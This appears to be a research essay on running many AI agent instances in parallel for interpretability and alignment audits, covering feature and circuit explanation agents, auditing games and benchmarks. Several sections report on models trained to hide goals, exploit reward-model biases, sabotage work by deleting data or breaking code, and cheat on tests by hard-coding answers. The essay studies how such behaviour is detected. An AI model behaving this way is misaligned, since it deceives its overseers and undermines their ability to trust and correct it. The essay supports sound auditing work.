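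Liu and colleagues found different input and output meanings in 70.7% of the 215 features for which DAFI had good descriptions of both. This doesn't contradict the 15%, because most of the differing meanings were naturally associated. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In 7% of cases the meanings had no evident connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

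A single instance can discover such effects by steering the feature, so its job doesn't have to wait for any other feature's label. But steering shows the effect of changing that feature within a working network, where later layers combine its contribution with those of other active features. The effect may differ from one passage to the next, and a label for the feature alone can't fully describe this.

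Some work can start only after the features have been labelled. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used features to study how language-model agents behave, and reports that correctly labelled features were often of little interest individually but revealed meaningful patterns when a language model grouped those with similar explanations. This grouping adds only one stage after all the labelling jobs.

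Lessons from some jobs can also improve others. DAFI keeps notes on successful revisions and turns recurring ones into general advice for later features. After 120 features, its pass rate on 50 others had risen from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the improvement in the pass rate came from the first 20 features. A laboratory could therefore explain 20 features first and give the resulting advice to thousands of instances working in parallel.

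### The length of the loop inside each job

Each feature can be explained independently, but a single explanation usually takes several steps in sequence. DAFI took an average of 2.9 rounds per feature across 250 features. It finished 145 of them in two rounds or fewer, and only eight reached the limit of ten. A round usually involves one or two experiments in sequence, since the agent may first find passages that activate the feature and then intervene in them. Including the first draft, a typical explanation probably takes four to eight experiments in sequence. InterpAgent allows up to four revisions, so an explanation takes up to about five.

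Some of these steps depend on each other for good reason. For one feature, DAFI tried nearly all of Gemma's 256,000 tokens one at a time, and none activated it. It then repeated the scan with the word "Despite" before each token, and 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". A batch could have found this pattern in one round only if somebody had thought to include "Despite" among the contexts.

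The whole chain still fits into one short job. InterpAgent made 13 calls to a language model per feature and took about three minutes, compared with seven seconds for a one-shot explanation. A full pass through DAFI's pipeline takes eight to ten minutes, so a typical feature needs at most about 40 minutes, and ten passes would take less than two hours. A long run can also make the result worse. The SPAR agent sometimes found the right explanation but kept refining it and ended with a worse one, partly because it had lost track of earlier findings.

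At InterpAgent's speed, one instance would need about 800 hours to explain 16,384 features. With one instance per feature, the work would take three minutes. The cost depends mostly on the model and the length of the loop. With GPT-4o mini, explaining all the features would cost about $3 with one-shot explanations and about $100 with InterpAgent. The SPAR agent, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, would cost between $6,400 and $28,000. At the same rates, explaining the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost $6,000 with one-shot explanations, $183,000 with InterpAgent, and between $12 million and $51 million with the SPAR agent.

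A laboratory with a dictionary that large would probably give every feature a one-shot label and save the longer loop for a small selection. Selecting features by low score would miss many noisy features and at least some output features, because they score well. It would be safer to select the features that a particular investigation relies on, and to run a random sample of high-scoring features through the loop to see how often their labels change.

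## Explaining a circuit one component at a time

A laboratory could divide a circuit in the same way as a dictionary of features, by giving each instance one head or MLP layer to explain. But the parts of a circuit work together, so the explanation of one head may depend partly on what another head does. Nevertheless, two teams built systems in 2026 that give each component its own job.

### Six published circuits

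Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that people had already explained. Two perform the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four complete a range of years, form acronyms, recall an object's colour, and track which object is in which box. Each circuit has 8 to 64 components, which the original researchers had sorted by role into two to seven groups.

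The team ran the agent separately on each component. For each run, they specified the component and the token position of interest, and asked the agent to consider interactions with other components. They didn't list the rest of the circuit, and no run had access to another run's findings. Runs averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds. Since no run has to wait for another, 64 instances could explain the 64 heads of the box-tracking circuit in about five rounds, while one instance working through the heads in turn would need 288.

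After these runs, Claude Opus 4.1 read all the descriptions for each token position, with a summary of the evidence, and grouped the components by role. It ran no new experiments at this stage.

The run on head 9.9, one of the name movers, is an example of a single job. From the starting data, the agent noticed that the head attends strongly to the person who is not giving anything (81% to 87% of its attention in three examples) and promotes that person's name. It wrote five hypotheses, including a head for recipients of gifts, a more general head for "the other person", and a preference for names at certain positions. It then requested five kinds of experiment at once: trying other verbs, reversing the order of the names, adding a third person, running a patching test, and taking logit-lens readings on the new sentences.

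The agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the person who is not acting and promotes that name, but only for human names in social situations. According to Wang and colleagues, the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The agent had attributed to head 9.9 a choice that depends on earlier heads.

The agent made this mistake partly because its patching tool replaces a component's output, so it could not change only what earlier heads send to head 9.9. An instance with path patching could test the paths from all 108 heads in earlier layers into head 9.9's query as one batch. It would find the S-inhibition heads without seeing another instance's work, but it would not yet know what information they carry.

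### A test that favours good guesses

Haklay and colleagues scored each explanation by giving it to GPT-5 with the published descriptions of the circuit's groups and asking which description the explanation matched. They scored the descriptions of the agent's groups similarly. They also paired the agent's groups with the published ones in the most favourable way and measured how many components were in the right group.

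The agent did about as well as the one-shot explainer, and both came fairly close to the human explanations without consistently matching them. This is only weak evidence that a laboratory could skip the rounds and explain every component from one fixed set of experiments, because the test was unlikely to reveal any advantage from iteration.

Claude Opus 4.1, which both systems use, had already memorised the Mary-and-John circuit. When the team asked it about the circuit without any experiments, its answers gave the right role for at least 16 of the 18 heads on their list and wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group. Yet its analysis contained no mention of recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so the team would probably have missed the memorisation without testing for it. The judge, GPT-5, had also memorised parts of the circuit.

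Claude did not recognise the box-tracking circuit and said so each time the team asked. It still guessed that early heads would link each object to its box and late heads would retrieve the object, which is broadly what the original researchers found. A guess like this can score well when the judge only has to choose among four descriptions.

On other tasks, a system can find the right group with even less knowledge. The published circuit for completing years has two groups, one containing all four MLP layers and the other all eight heads, so a system can separate them by component type alone. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the two previous-token heads are the only ones that act at the word after the first "John". The grouping step handles each position separately, so it can hardly group them with the wrong components.

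The agent can also lose marks for an accurate explanation. The researchers who traced the box-tracking circuit had labelled 40 heads as fetching the right object. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples and found that 28 of them attended most to the right object in fewer than half the examples. The output of head 24.5 most strongly promoted a wrong object 66% of the time. An agent that reported this would be marked wrong because its description disagreed with the published label.

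Findings that go beyond the published account also don't raise the score. For example, the agent tested head 9.9 on sentences about companies and found that the head did not respond. The one-shot explainer could not have run that test, but the finding did not help the agent's score because the published description doesn't mention companies.

### Adding noise to the results

If the systems were only reciting what they remembered, the experimental results would not affect their explanations. Haklay and colleagues tested this on the Mary-and-John task by replacing each result with

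(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result,

where the shuffled result contains the same numbers in random order. At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 they are pure noise. Both systems' accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α rose above 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain their performance.

The steady accuracy at lower noise levels could still come from memory, or it could come from comparing sentences. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary". At α = 0.7, that weight falls to about 24%, and a randomly chosen word receives about 56%. Anyone who saw only this sentence would pick the wrong word. But the systems get ten sentences, and if the shuffle differs between them, the 56% lands on different words while the 24% stays on the right name. A careful reader could then recover the pattern without remembering anything about the circuit.

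The noise test therefore shows that both systems use the evidence, but not whether the agent's extra rounds improve its explanations.

### Swapping one head for another

Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that needs neither published labels nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the team first swapped the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ, for keys and queries), and then separately those that determine what it copies (OV, for output and value). They defined the distance between the heads as

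½ · (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence, between the model's output probabilities before and after the swap.

A good grouping puts each head close to the others in its group and far from heads in other groups. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b). For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for the five tasks with more than one group of heads.

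| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better than the one-shot explainer on two tasks and worse on three, and the gaps are mostly within the variation between runs. This result is harder to dismiss than the first comparison because disputed labels and a lenient judge cannot affect it. However, the score depends only on the grouping, so a detailed explanation scores no higher than a vague one that leads to the same groups. The score may also be a poor measure on some tasks. The published groups score only 0.02 on the colours task, and on the Pythia task the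 score was almost unrelated to how well a grouping agreed with the published one.

The swaps could also be useful during an investigation, because they compare heads directly, which the separate jobs never do. The 18 heads in the Mary-and-John list form 153 pairs. Testing these pairs doesn't require any explanations, so a laboratory could run all the swaps alongside the explanation jobs and give the distances to the instance that does the grouping.

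The one-shot explainer could also repeat the grouping many times in parallel and keep the version with the best swap score. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, its best grouping scored 0.21, the same as the published groups.

### A benchmark with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using models whose mechanisms are known but not famous. Their benchmark, *AgenticInterpBench*, contains 84 small transformers whose circuits have 163 components in total. Each model performs a simple task such as counting, sorting or matching symbols. Earlier researchers had built the collection by compiling a short program for each task into a transformer, then retraining the model so that its weights looked more natural while each component kept its role in the program. Khan and colleagues used the programs to write down the role of every component, and left out the collection's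 two Mary-and-John models.

The HyVE system observes each component once and then tests up to three hypotheses about it, so a component needs at most four experiments in sequence, not counting reruns of faulty code. HyVE then gives the component one of five tags and a one-sentence description, and finally infers the task the whole circuit performs.

The team ran HyVE on four language models. Two other models judged the descriptions, and the lower of the two scores counted.

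| Model running HyVE | Right tag | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Right task description | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because labelling every MLP layer a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator" would be right 64% of the time without running an experiment. Mappers transform each position separately, and aggregators summarise several positions. Of the 120 MLP layers, 72 are mappers, and 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators.

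The task descriptions are also weak evidence that HyVE understood the circuit. HyVE receives examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and it is instructed to trust them over the mechanisms it found if the two conflict. It can therefore infer the task even if its component descriptions are wrong. The component descriptions are the best measure of the three, and none of the models averaged above 0.6 on them.

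### What the validation rounds add

Without the validation stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude, and from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. The drop for GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, because its score had a standard deviation of four percentage points when Khan and colleagues repeated full runs on 31 of the tasks. Gemini's standard deviation was only one point, so its 14-point drop is much more convincing.

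These results seem to favour iteration more than Haklay and colleagues' comparison does, as do the gains that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report for individual features. But removing validation removes the interventions as well as the later rounds, whereas the one-shot explainer in the earlier comparison did receive patching results. HyVE might recover much of the loss by running a standard set of interventions on every component, in a single batch, before writing its first hypothesis.

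GPT-5.4 may have gained so little from validation because nearly half of its code failed to run. In a sample of 17 components, human raters scored its test designs highest, at an average of 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. Yet on the full benchmark, it reached a supported hypothesis within three rounds less often than Gemini or Claude. Claude did so most often, and Qwen3-Coder left many components unresolved. Common errors included mismatched array sizes and misuse of the software library, which better tools could prevent.

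The three proprietary models rarely had trouble forming a hypothesis that fitted their observations. One of the researchers reviewed the same sample and judged each model's hypothesis fully supported by its observations for 16 of the 17 components. The models had more trouble designing and running an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

For example, in the model that computes the running fraction of "x" symbols, HyVE described the attention head as attending mainly to positions that contain an "x", but the head attends evenly to every position so far. For the string "c x a", where each "x" is marked 1 and every other symbol 0, even attention averages 0, 1 and 0, which gives the right answer of 1/3. Attending mainly to the "x" would give a number close to 1. One of HyVE's plans for testing the head was to replace its output with an average and see how the model's output changed.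 That would disrupt the model's output whichever description was correct, so neither this test nor more of the same kind could expose the mistake.

### What each job knows about the others

HyVE's jobs are less independent than those of Haklay and colleagues. Each job starts with a list of all the circuit's components and HyVE's findings about those it has already explained. In the running-fraction model, the job for the head can begin from the finding that the MLP layer marks each "x", and HyVE's description of the head refers to those marks. Without that finding, an instance might learn that the head averages something, but it would also have to work out what.

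Passing on the findings also means the jobs must run in sequence. A circuit with ten components could require up to 40 experiments in a row, compared with four if all ten jobs ran at once. A laboratory could instead run the jobs in parallel, pool the findings, and repeat any job whose conclusion no longer fits them. Even if it repeated every job once, it would run at most eight experiments in sequence.

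The benchmark provides little evidence about how well such a plan would work on a large circuit. Its circuits have 1.94 components on average, so a typical job involves only one other component. Some have just one component, so splitting them by component changes nothing.

Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model from Meta. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Five heads carry the numbers to the last token, and one MLP layer contributes to the calculation. The output of the other four components looks related to the answer, but removing them makes little or no difference. The team kept these four to see whether HyVE would wrongly conclude that they help produce the answer.

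Human raters judged that Claude had explained eight of the ten components correctly and two partly, GPT-5.4 six correctly and three partly, and Gemini one correctly and two partly. Gemini had the best task descriptions on the benchmark, but it often took logit-lens readings as proof of a causal role. For example, the output of the MLP in layer 31 ranks the right answer among its top five tokens on 57% of prompts, but removing that MLP lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

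The models probably did not recall the circuit from training, because the paper that first described it appeared after their reported training cut-offs. But ten components in one circuit are a small sample, and the team worked out the reference roles themselves. The evidence they list for the two redundant MLP layers comes from intervening on one layer at a time, so one layer could in principle be backing up the other.

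### A head that matters only when others fail

Three heads in the Llama circuit carry the third number, C. The table gives the model's accuracy on 99 addition problems after removing some of these heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.3 | 75% |
| 15.31 | 98% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12% |

When HyVE removed head 16.1 alone, accuracy did not fall. An instance that studied only this head would find that it puts about half its attention on C but seems to have no effect on the answer, and could reasonably conclude that the head doesn't matter. But when the other two heads are already gone, removing head 16.1 lowers accuracy from 41% to 12%. Head 16.1 is a backup, like the heads that took over from the name movers in GPT-2 small.

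HyVE first proposed that head 16.1 was one of the main carriers of C, but rejected this when removing the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by removing all three heads together. The job included the names of the other components, and HyVE lets the language model write its own code, so the model could remove any combination of heads.

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built would have had more difficulty. Its patching tool accepts several heads in one request but, according to its documentation, reports the effect for each head. The agent also didn't know which other heads were in the circuit. This weakness could not show up in the scores on the Mary-and-John task, because the team's list of 18 heads leaves out all eight backup name movers.

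An instance can discover a backup without reading anyone else's conclusions, as long as it has the list of components. With head 15.3 disabled, cutting off head 16.1's attention to C lowers accuracy from 75% to 52%, so testing the two heads together is enough to reveal the effect. When removing a component has no effect, a laboratory could require the instance to remove it again together with each of the others in turn. In a circuit of ten components, that takes nine tests, which can all run at once. Without the list, the instance would have to try all 1,023 other heads in the model. If a head matters only when two others are removed, the instance needs 36 tests instead of nine, one for each pair of other components.

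Both studies gave their systems this list, so neither measures how well an investigation would go if the systems had to find the components first. A search that removed one head at a time would have missed head 16.1, so no instance would have been assigned to explain it.

### Putting the pieces together

Backup heads are one reason to run further experiments after the separate jobs have finished. Another is that two jobs may produce conflicting accounts. One instance might report that head 9.9 selects the right name, while another reports that an S-inhibition head does. Path patching between the two heads could help show which account is right, but neither Haklay and colleagues' system nor HyVE can run that experiment at the end, because the grouping step in the former and the summary step in the latter work only from what the earlier jobs reported.

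The studies also did not directly score this part of the work. HyVE writes a short account of how information flows between the components, but Khan and colleagues evaluated only the task description that follows it. Haklay and colleagues scored the roles of components and groups, but not an account of how the groups work together. A system could therefore do well in either study without being able to explain how the circuit produces "Mary".

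## Running many audits of one model in parallel

Auditing games test a whole investigation, unlike the two circuit studies. Researchers train a hidden behaviour or goal into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The investigators have no list of places to look, and they win only if their final answer is right. AI agents can play the same game many times in parallel, so these games are good evidence of how much extra instances help.

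### The hidden goal

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these games in 2025. It exploits a weakness in how developers train language models. During training, a language model often learns to write responses that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. A reward model can have biases, meaning that it gives high scores for things people don't want. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in the game as one that exploits such biases while concealing that it does so. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the model had about 50 of these biases. For example, it always preferred recipes that use chocolate, and it avoided telling people to see a doctor.

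Each of these looks like an odd habit on its own. To win, investigators had to find the goal behind the habits. Three of the four human teams succeeded. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result shows little more than that people can win.

### How an audit follows leads

An audit usually moves from a clue to a hypothesis and then to a test. In an example from Anthropic, an agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed the hypothesis by questioning the model.

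*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two longer audits. Its benchmark contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. In one audit, the model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. A sparse autoencoder showed the auditing agent features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until it found a bias against regulating AI in particular.

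In the other audit, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent used a tool that makes a model write the user's message instead of its own reply, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism.

The agent could hardly have planned these questions before it saw the clues. But each chain of questions has only two or three dependent steps, and some steps can be split into tests that run in parallel. For example, once the agent suspects that the user's employer matters, it can try twenty employers at once.

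### From 13% to 42%

In July 2025, Anthropic gave Marks and colleagues' game to an auditing agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the human teams had similar tools. A single run found the hidden goal 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the team ran many copies in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Boyer reports that the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports and that each original run took three to eight hours.

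If each run has a chance p of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for p = 13%.

| Runs | At least one is right | At least two are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0% |
| 4 | 43% | 8% |
| 10 | 75% | 38% |
| 20 | 94% | 75% |

An outer agent that always recognised a correct report would have won 75% of the time with ten reports. The real outer agent did about as well as that ideal agent would have done with only four reports.

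Correlated errors probably didn't reduce the 75%, so they probably don't explain the gap. All the runs had the same target and could start from the same state, so they differed only because of randomness in the agent's responses. One run's success doesn't change another's chances, and the 13% already reflects any blind spot the runs shared.

The outer agent must then have overlooked right answers. Its success rate can be written as

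42% = 75% · s + 25% · c,

where s is its chance of giving the right answer when at least one report contains it, and c is its chance when none does. If c is zero, s is 56%. If the outer agent could sometimes work out the goal from reports that had all missed it, so that c is 20%, then s is only 49%. It therefore failed at least 44% of the time when somebody had already found the answer.

Shared errors could have led the outer agent to a wrong answer at this stage. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports would be right. If several of the others gave the same wrong theory, the outer agent might easily have treated their agreement as confirmation. An outer agent that accepted a finding only when at least two runs reported it would win 38% of the time, close to what Anthropic measured.

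In this game, combining partial findings could plausibly help. One run might turn up the bottled water and another the chocolate, and the common cause might become apparent only when someone compares the two findings. An experimenter can measure this benefit by giving the outer agent ten reports that are all wrong and counting how often it wins.

These estimates are rough. VentureBeat gives the single-run success rate as 10–13%, and at 10% a perfect judge would win 65% of the time instead of 75%. Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent and warns that the agent's results on it may be unrepresentative.

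### Whole investigations in parallel

Each parallel job was a whole investigation, in which an agent formed its own hypotheses, chose its own experiments and had to run them in order. The improvement from 13% to 42% therefore doesn't show that a laboratory can divide one audit into steps and give each step to a different instance. The longest chain of experiments (the depth) was no shorter than in a single run, and the outer agent's work added to it.

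Running whole investigations in parallel can save a lot of time even when most of them fail. At a 13% success rate, a worker who repeated the audit until it succeeded would need about 7.7 runs on average, taking 23 to 62 hours. Ten runs started at once would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report within eight hours. Both figures assume that someone can recognise a correct report.

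Fixation is another reason to use fresh instances. An instance that has settled on a wrong theory may gain little from another eight hours, whereas a new one starts without that theory. Anthropic also reports that its agents sometimes had trouble keeping track of a long investigation. But an audit of three to eight hours, with a full set of tools and free choice of experiments, is a much larger job than a patching run specified by someone else.

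### Evidence lost in the summary

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic audit of five models. Three were versions of an internal model trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. An auditing agent called Petri, which turns short instructions into long test conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

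Petri's summaries and scores of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the overall report left those findings out, and the average scores looked like those of the benign models. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved erratically much more often than Anthropic's released models do, which probably hid the few serious cases.

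An average can hide a few cases of sabotage. If 20 of the 2,100 conversations contain clear sabotage and score 10 out of 10 for misbehaviour, while the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2 to about 2.08. Sorting the conversations by score puts the sabotage at the top of the list, and the researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

A laboratory could therefore improve the pooling with little effort by passing on the worst cases along with the average, but someone would still have to follow them up. One benign model, while acting as a monitor, wrote a clearly false and misleading report. That looks alarming on its own, but the researcher searched for further examples of clear sabotage in that model and couldn't confirm any.

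Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs to do damage but not to hide it, so the audit is weak evidence about models that conceal their aims. They also note that Petri alone would have caught all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A single agent can also lose evidence when it decides what to put in its report. *How good are slop vestigators* compared recent models on a benchmark in which they investigate a body of data and report what they find. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.6%, partly because Astra chose poorly among its own findings. Asking for a longer report of 5,000 words raised Astra's coverage by six percentage points, more than for any other model tested. An outer agent that reads only short reports would miss the findings Astra left out.

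### An outer agent that keeps investigating

Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on their own data. Some customers could use this to remove the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an agent that audits models for this kind of misuse. The agent reads the training data, questions the original and fine-tuned models, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The company treats any model that scores at or above a chosen threshold as harmful. The team audited eight harmful models and five benign ones, 20 times each.

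The combined version began with ten separate audits of the same model. A "super-auditor" then received the ten final assessments, could open the full transcripts, and gave the only score that counted. Its instructions were to read every transcript, investigate the model further, and gather enough evidence to justify its score if the ten audits disagreed.

The table shows what share of audits of harmful models reached the threshold under each of three limits on false positives (audits that wrongly flag a benign model).

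| False positives allowed | Single audit | Super-auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

The improvement is very large in the first row and moderate in the last. When no false positives are allowed, the threshold must be above the highest score any benign model received. The single agent audited benign models 100 times, and one audit that wrongly gave a high score could set the threshold. Allowing one false positive raises the single agent's detection rate from 5.6% to 20.3%. The super-auditor probably helped mainly by removing occasional false alarms, since it found only moderately more harmful models at the looser threshold.

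The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pooling from that of extra investigation, because the super-auditor did both. A useful baseline would be the plain average of the ten scores, which requires no further auditing. Another would be one agent with the tools and budget of all eleven.

Better tools had almost as large an effect as the super-auditor. A single agent that could also run a standard safety test, adapted to what it had found in the training data, detected 45.3% of the harmful models with no false positives and no pooling. Yet when the team added a tool that summarises the training data, the detection rate fell to 0%, and with a tool for running code it was 6.2%. Detection rates at zero false positives are evidently too unstable for precise comparisons.

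Each audit is a short job that takes about 24 turns over several minutes and costs about $1. Ten audits and a super-auditor would cost more than $10, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120.

Egler and colleagues modelled their super-auditor on Anthropic's outer agent. If Anthropic's agent also continued the investigation, some of its wins may have come from its own experiments rather than the ten reports. In that case, c in the earlier formula would be larger, and the agent would have overlooked even more of the right answers in the reports.

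### More runs or better evidence

*AuditBench* can be used to compare running an agent more often with giving it better tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built their agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran it 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools. Each run ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, or roughly 19,000 words. The agent then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

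The researchers used the 16 runs to measure success rates and did not combine their findings, but the rates can be used to estimate what combining them could achieve. The agent found the bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16 when its only tool was ordinary conversation. It succeeded in eight with the features from the sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with a tool that makes the model begin its reply with chosen words and tries many such openings automatically. A laboratory would need about 43 conversation-only runs, and a judge that always recognized the correct finding, to match the success rate of one run with that last tool. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single success in 16 runs, but the true number is probably still large.

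Average success rates can also make repetition look better than it is, because runs on the same model tend to fail together. Across all 56 models, the agent with ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. If it had that chance with every model, ten runs and a perfect judge would find about 99% of the behaviours. If it instead had a 71% chance with half of the models and no chance with the others, the average would be the same, but any number of runs would miss half of the behaviours. The real results vary widely. The agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17.

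Many of these failures occurred after a tool had provided a good clue. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which point directly at the behaviour, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't look for the cheating. In another case, summaries of earlier conversations described a model that became more and more enthusiastic, which was the hidden behaviour, but the agents interpreted it as flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis but easy to check it.

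More runs will help with this only if some of them produce different ideas. A laboratory could instead use the same computing power to refine the best ideas so far. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases that a reward model might have and then improve the proposals over several rounds. One bias they found was a preference for responses with redundant spacing. Their evolutionary search beat a flat search that made many proposals and kept the best. This is evidence that working in sequence helps, although many proposals can still run in parallel within each round.

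### Batches within one audit

The best tools in *AuditBench* let the auditing agent test many prompts in a single step. For each of three techniques, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results together. The agent could add a hint about what to look for. These tools raised success rates from 35.5% to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same three techniques without the second model gave no improvement, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%.

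Part of the reason is that agents often made little use of the plain tools. One tool let the agent give the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, but the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Another tool let the agent choose the first words of the model's response, but it often picked words that the model would probably have written anyway. A batch of varied prompts makes up for this, because the agent doesn't have to think of each prompt itself.

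The benefit depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the target. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the batch version of raw-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs. For the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. So the batches removed some trial and error, mostly from audits that were already fairly easy.

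An earlier round of parallel work can make the later investigation worse. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each target with 106 standard instructions and saved the 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations. The agent could read summaries of all 50 before and during its own audit. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Out of 64 runs, the number in which it found the tendency to defer to users rose from 17 to 41, but the number in which it found the concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

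Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri. The standard instructions focus on high-stakes sabotage, which was irrelevant to most of the hidden behaviours, so better instructions might have helped. But any outer agent that reads ten reports before starting work could be distracted in the same way. A laboratory could run a few instances without the reports and compare their conclusions with the outer agent's.

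### Thousands of small investigations

Parallel investigations are easier to use when each has its own question, because nobody has to choose one winner. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that ran thousands of them. It works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts.
2. Have another model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
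3. Give each behaviour to an agent, which runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. In each experiment, the agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a Gemma model kept making the same mistake in a piece of code. The agent suspected that the parameter names "min" and "max" had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should make the mistake rarer, which one edited prompt can test.

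Even if every experiment depends on the one before, an investigation has at most 15 experiments in sequence, and thousands of investigations can run at once. At 30 responses per experiment, the longest investigation needs about 450 responses from the model. Splitting a large set of behaviours into parallel investigations is like labelling the features of an autoencoder.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results to test interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

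The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal relation between them. The transcript usually showed the feature and the behaviour already. A laboratory can collect such descriptions in one large batch, but on this evidence they can't replace experiments that test for a cause. The behaviours were fairly simple, however, and Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader.

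CHIVE avoids the selection problem that limited Anthropic's outer agent, but it would be poorly suited to Marks and colleagues' game. One investigation could correctly explain when the model recommends chocolate, and another could explain when it recommends bottled water, but none of CHIVE's four steps would compare the two explanations and suggest that the same hidden goal causes both behaviors.

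## Handing an unfinished investigation to a fresh AI instance

Short-lived instances can pass a chain of dependent experiments from one to the next only if written notes convey what each new instance needs. The fourth premise of the argument for long-running workers is that notes cannot do this.

### Knowledge that never reaches the notes

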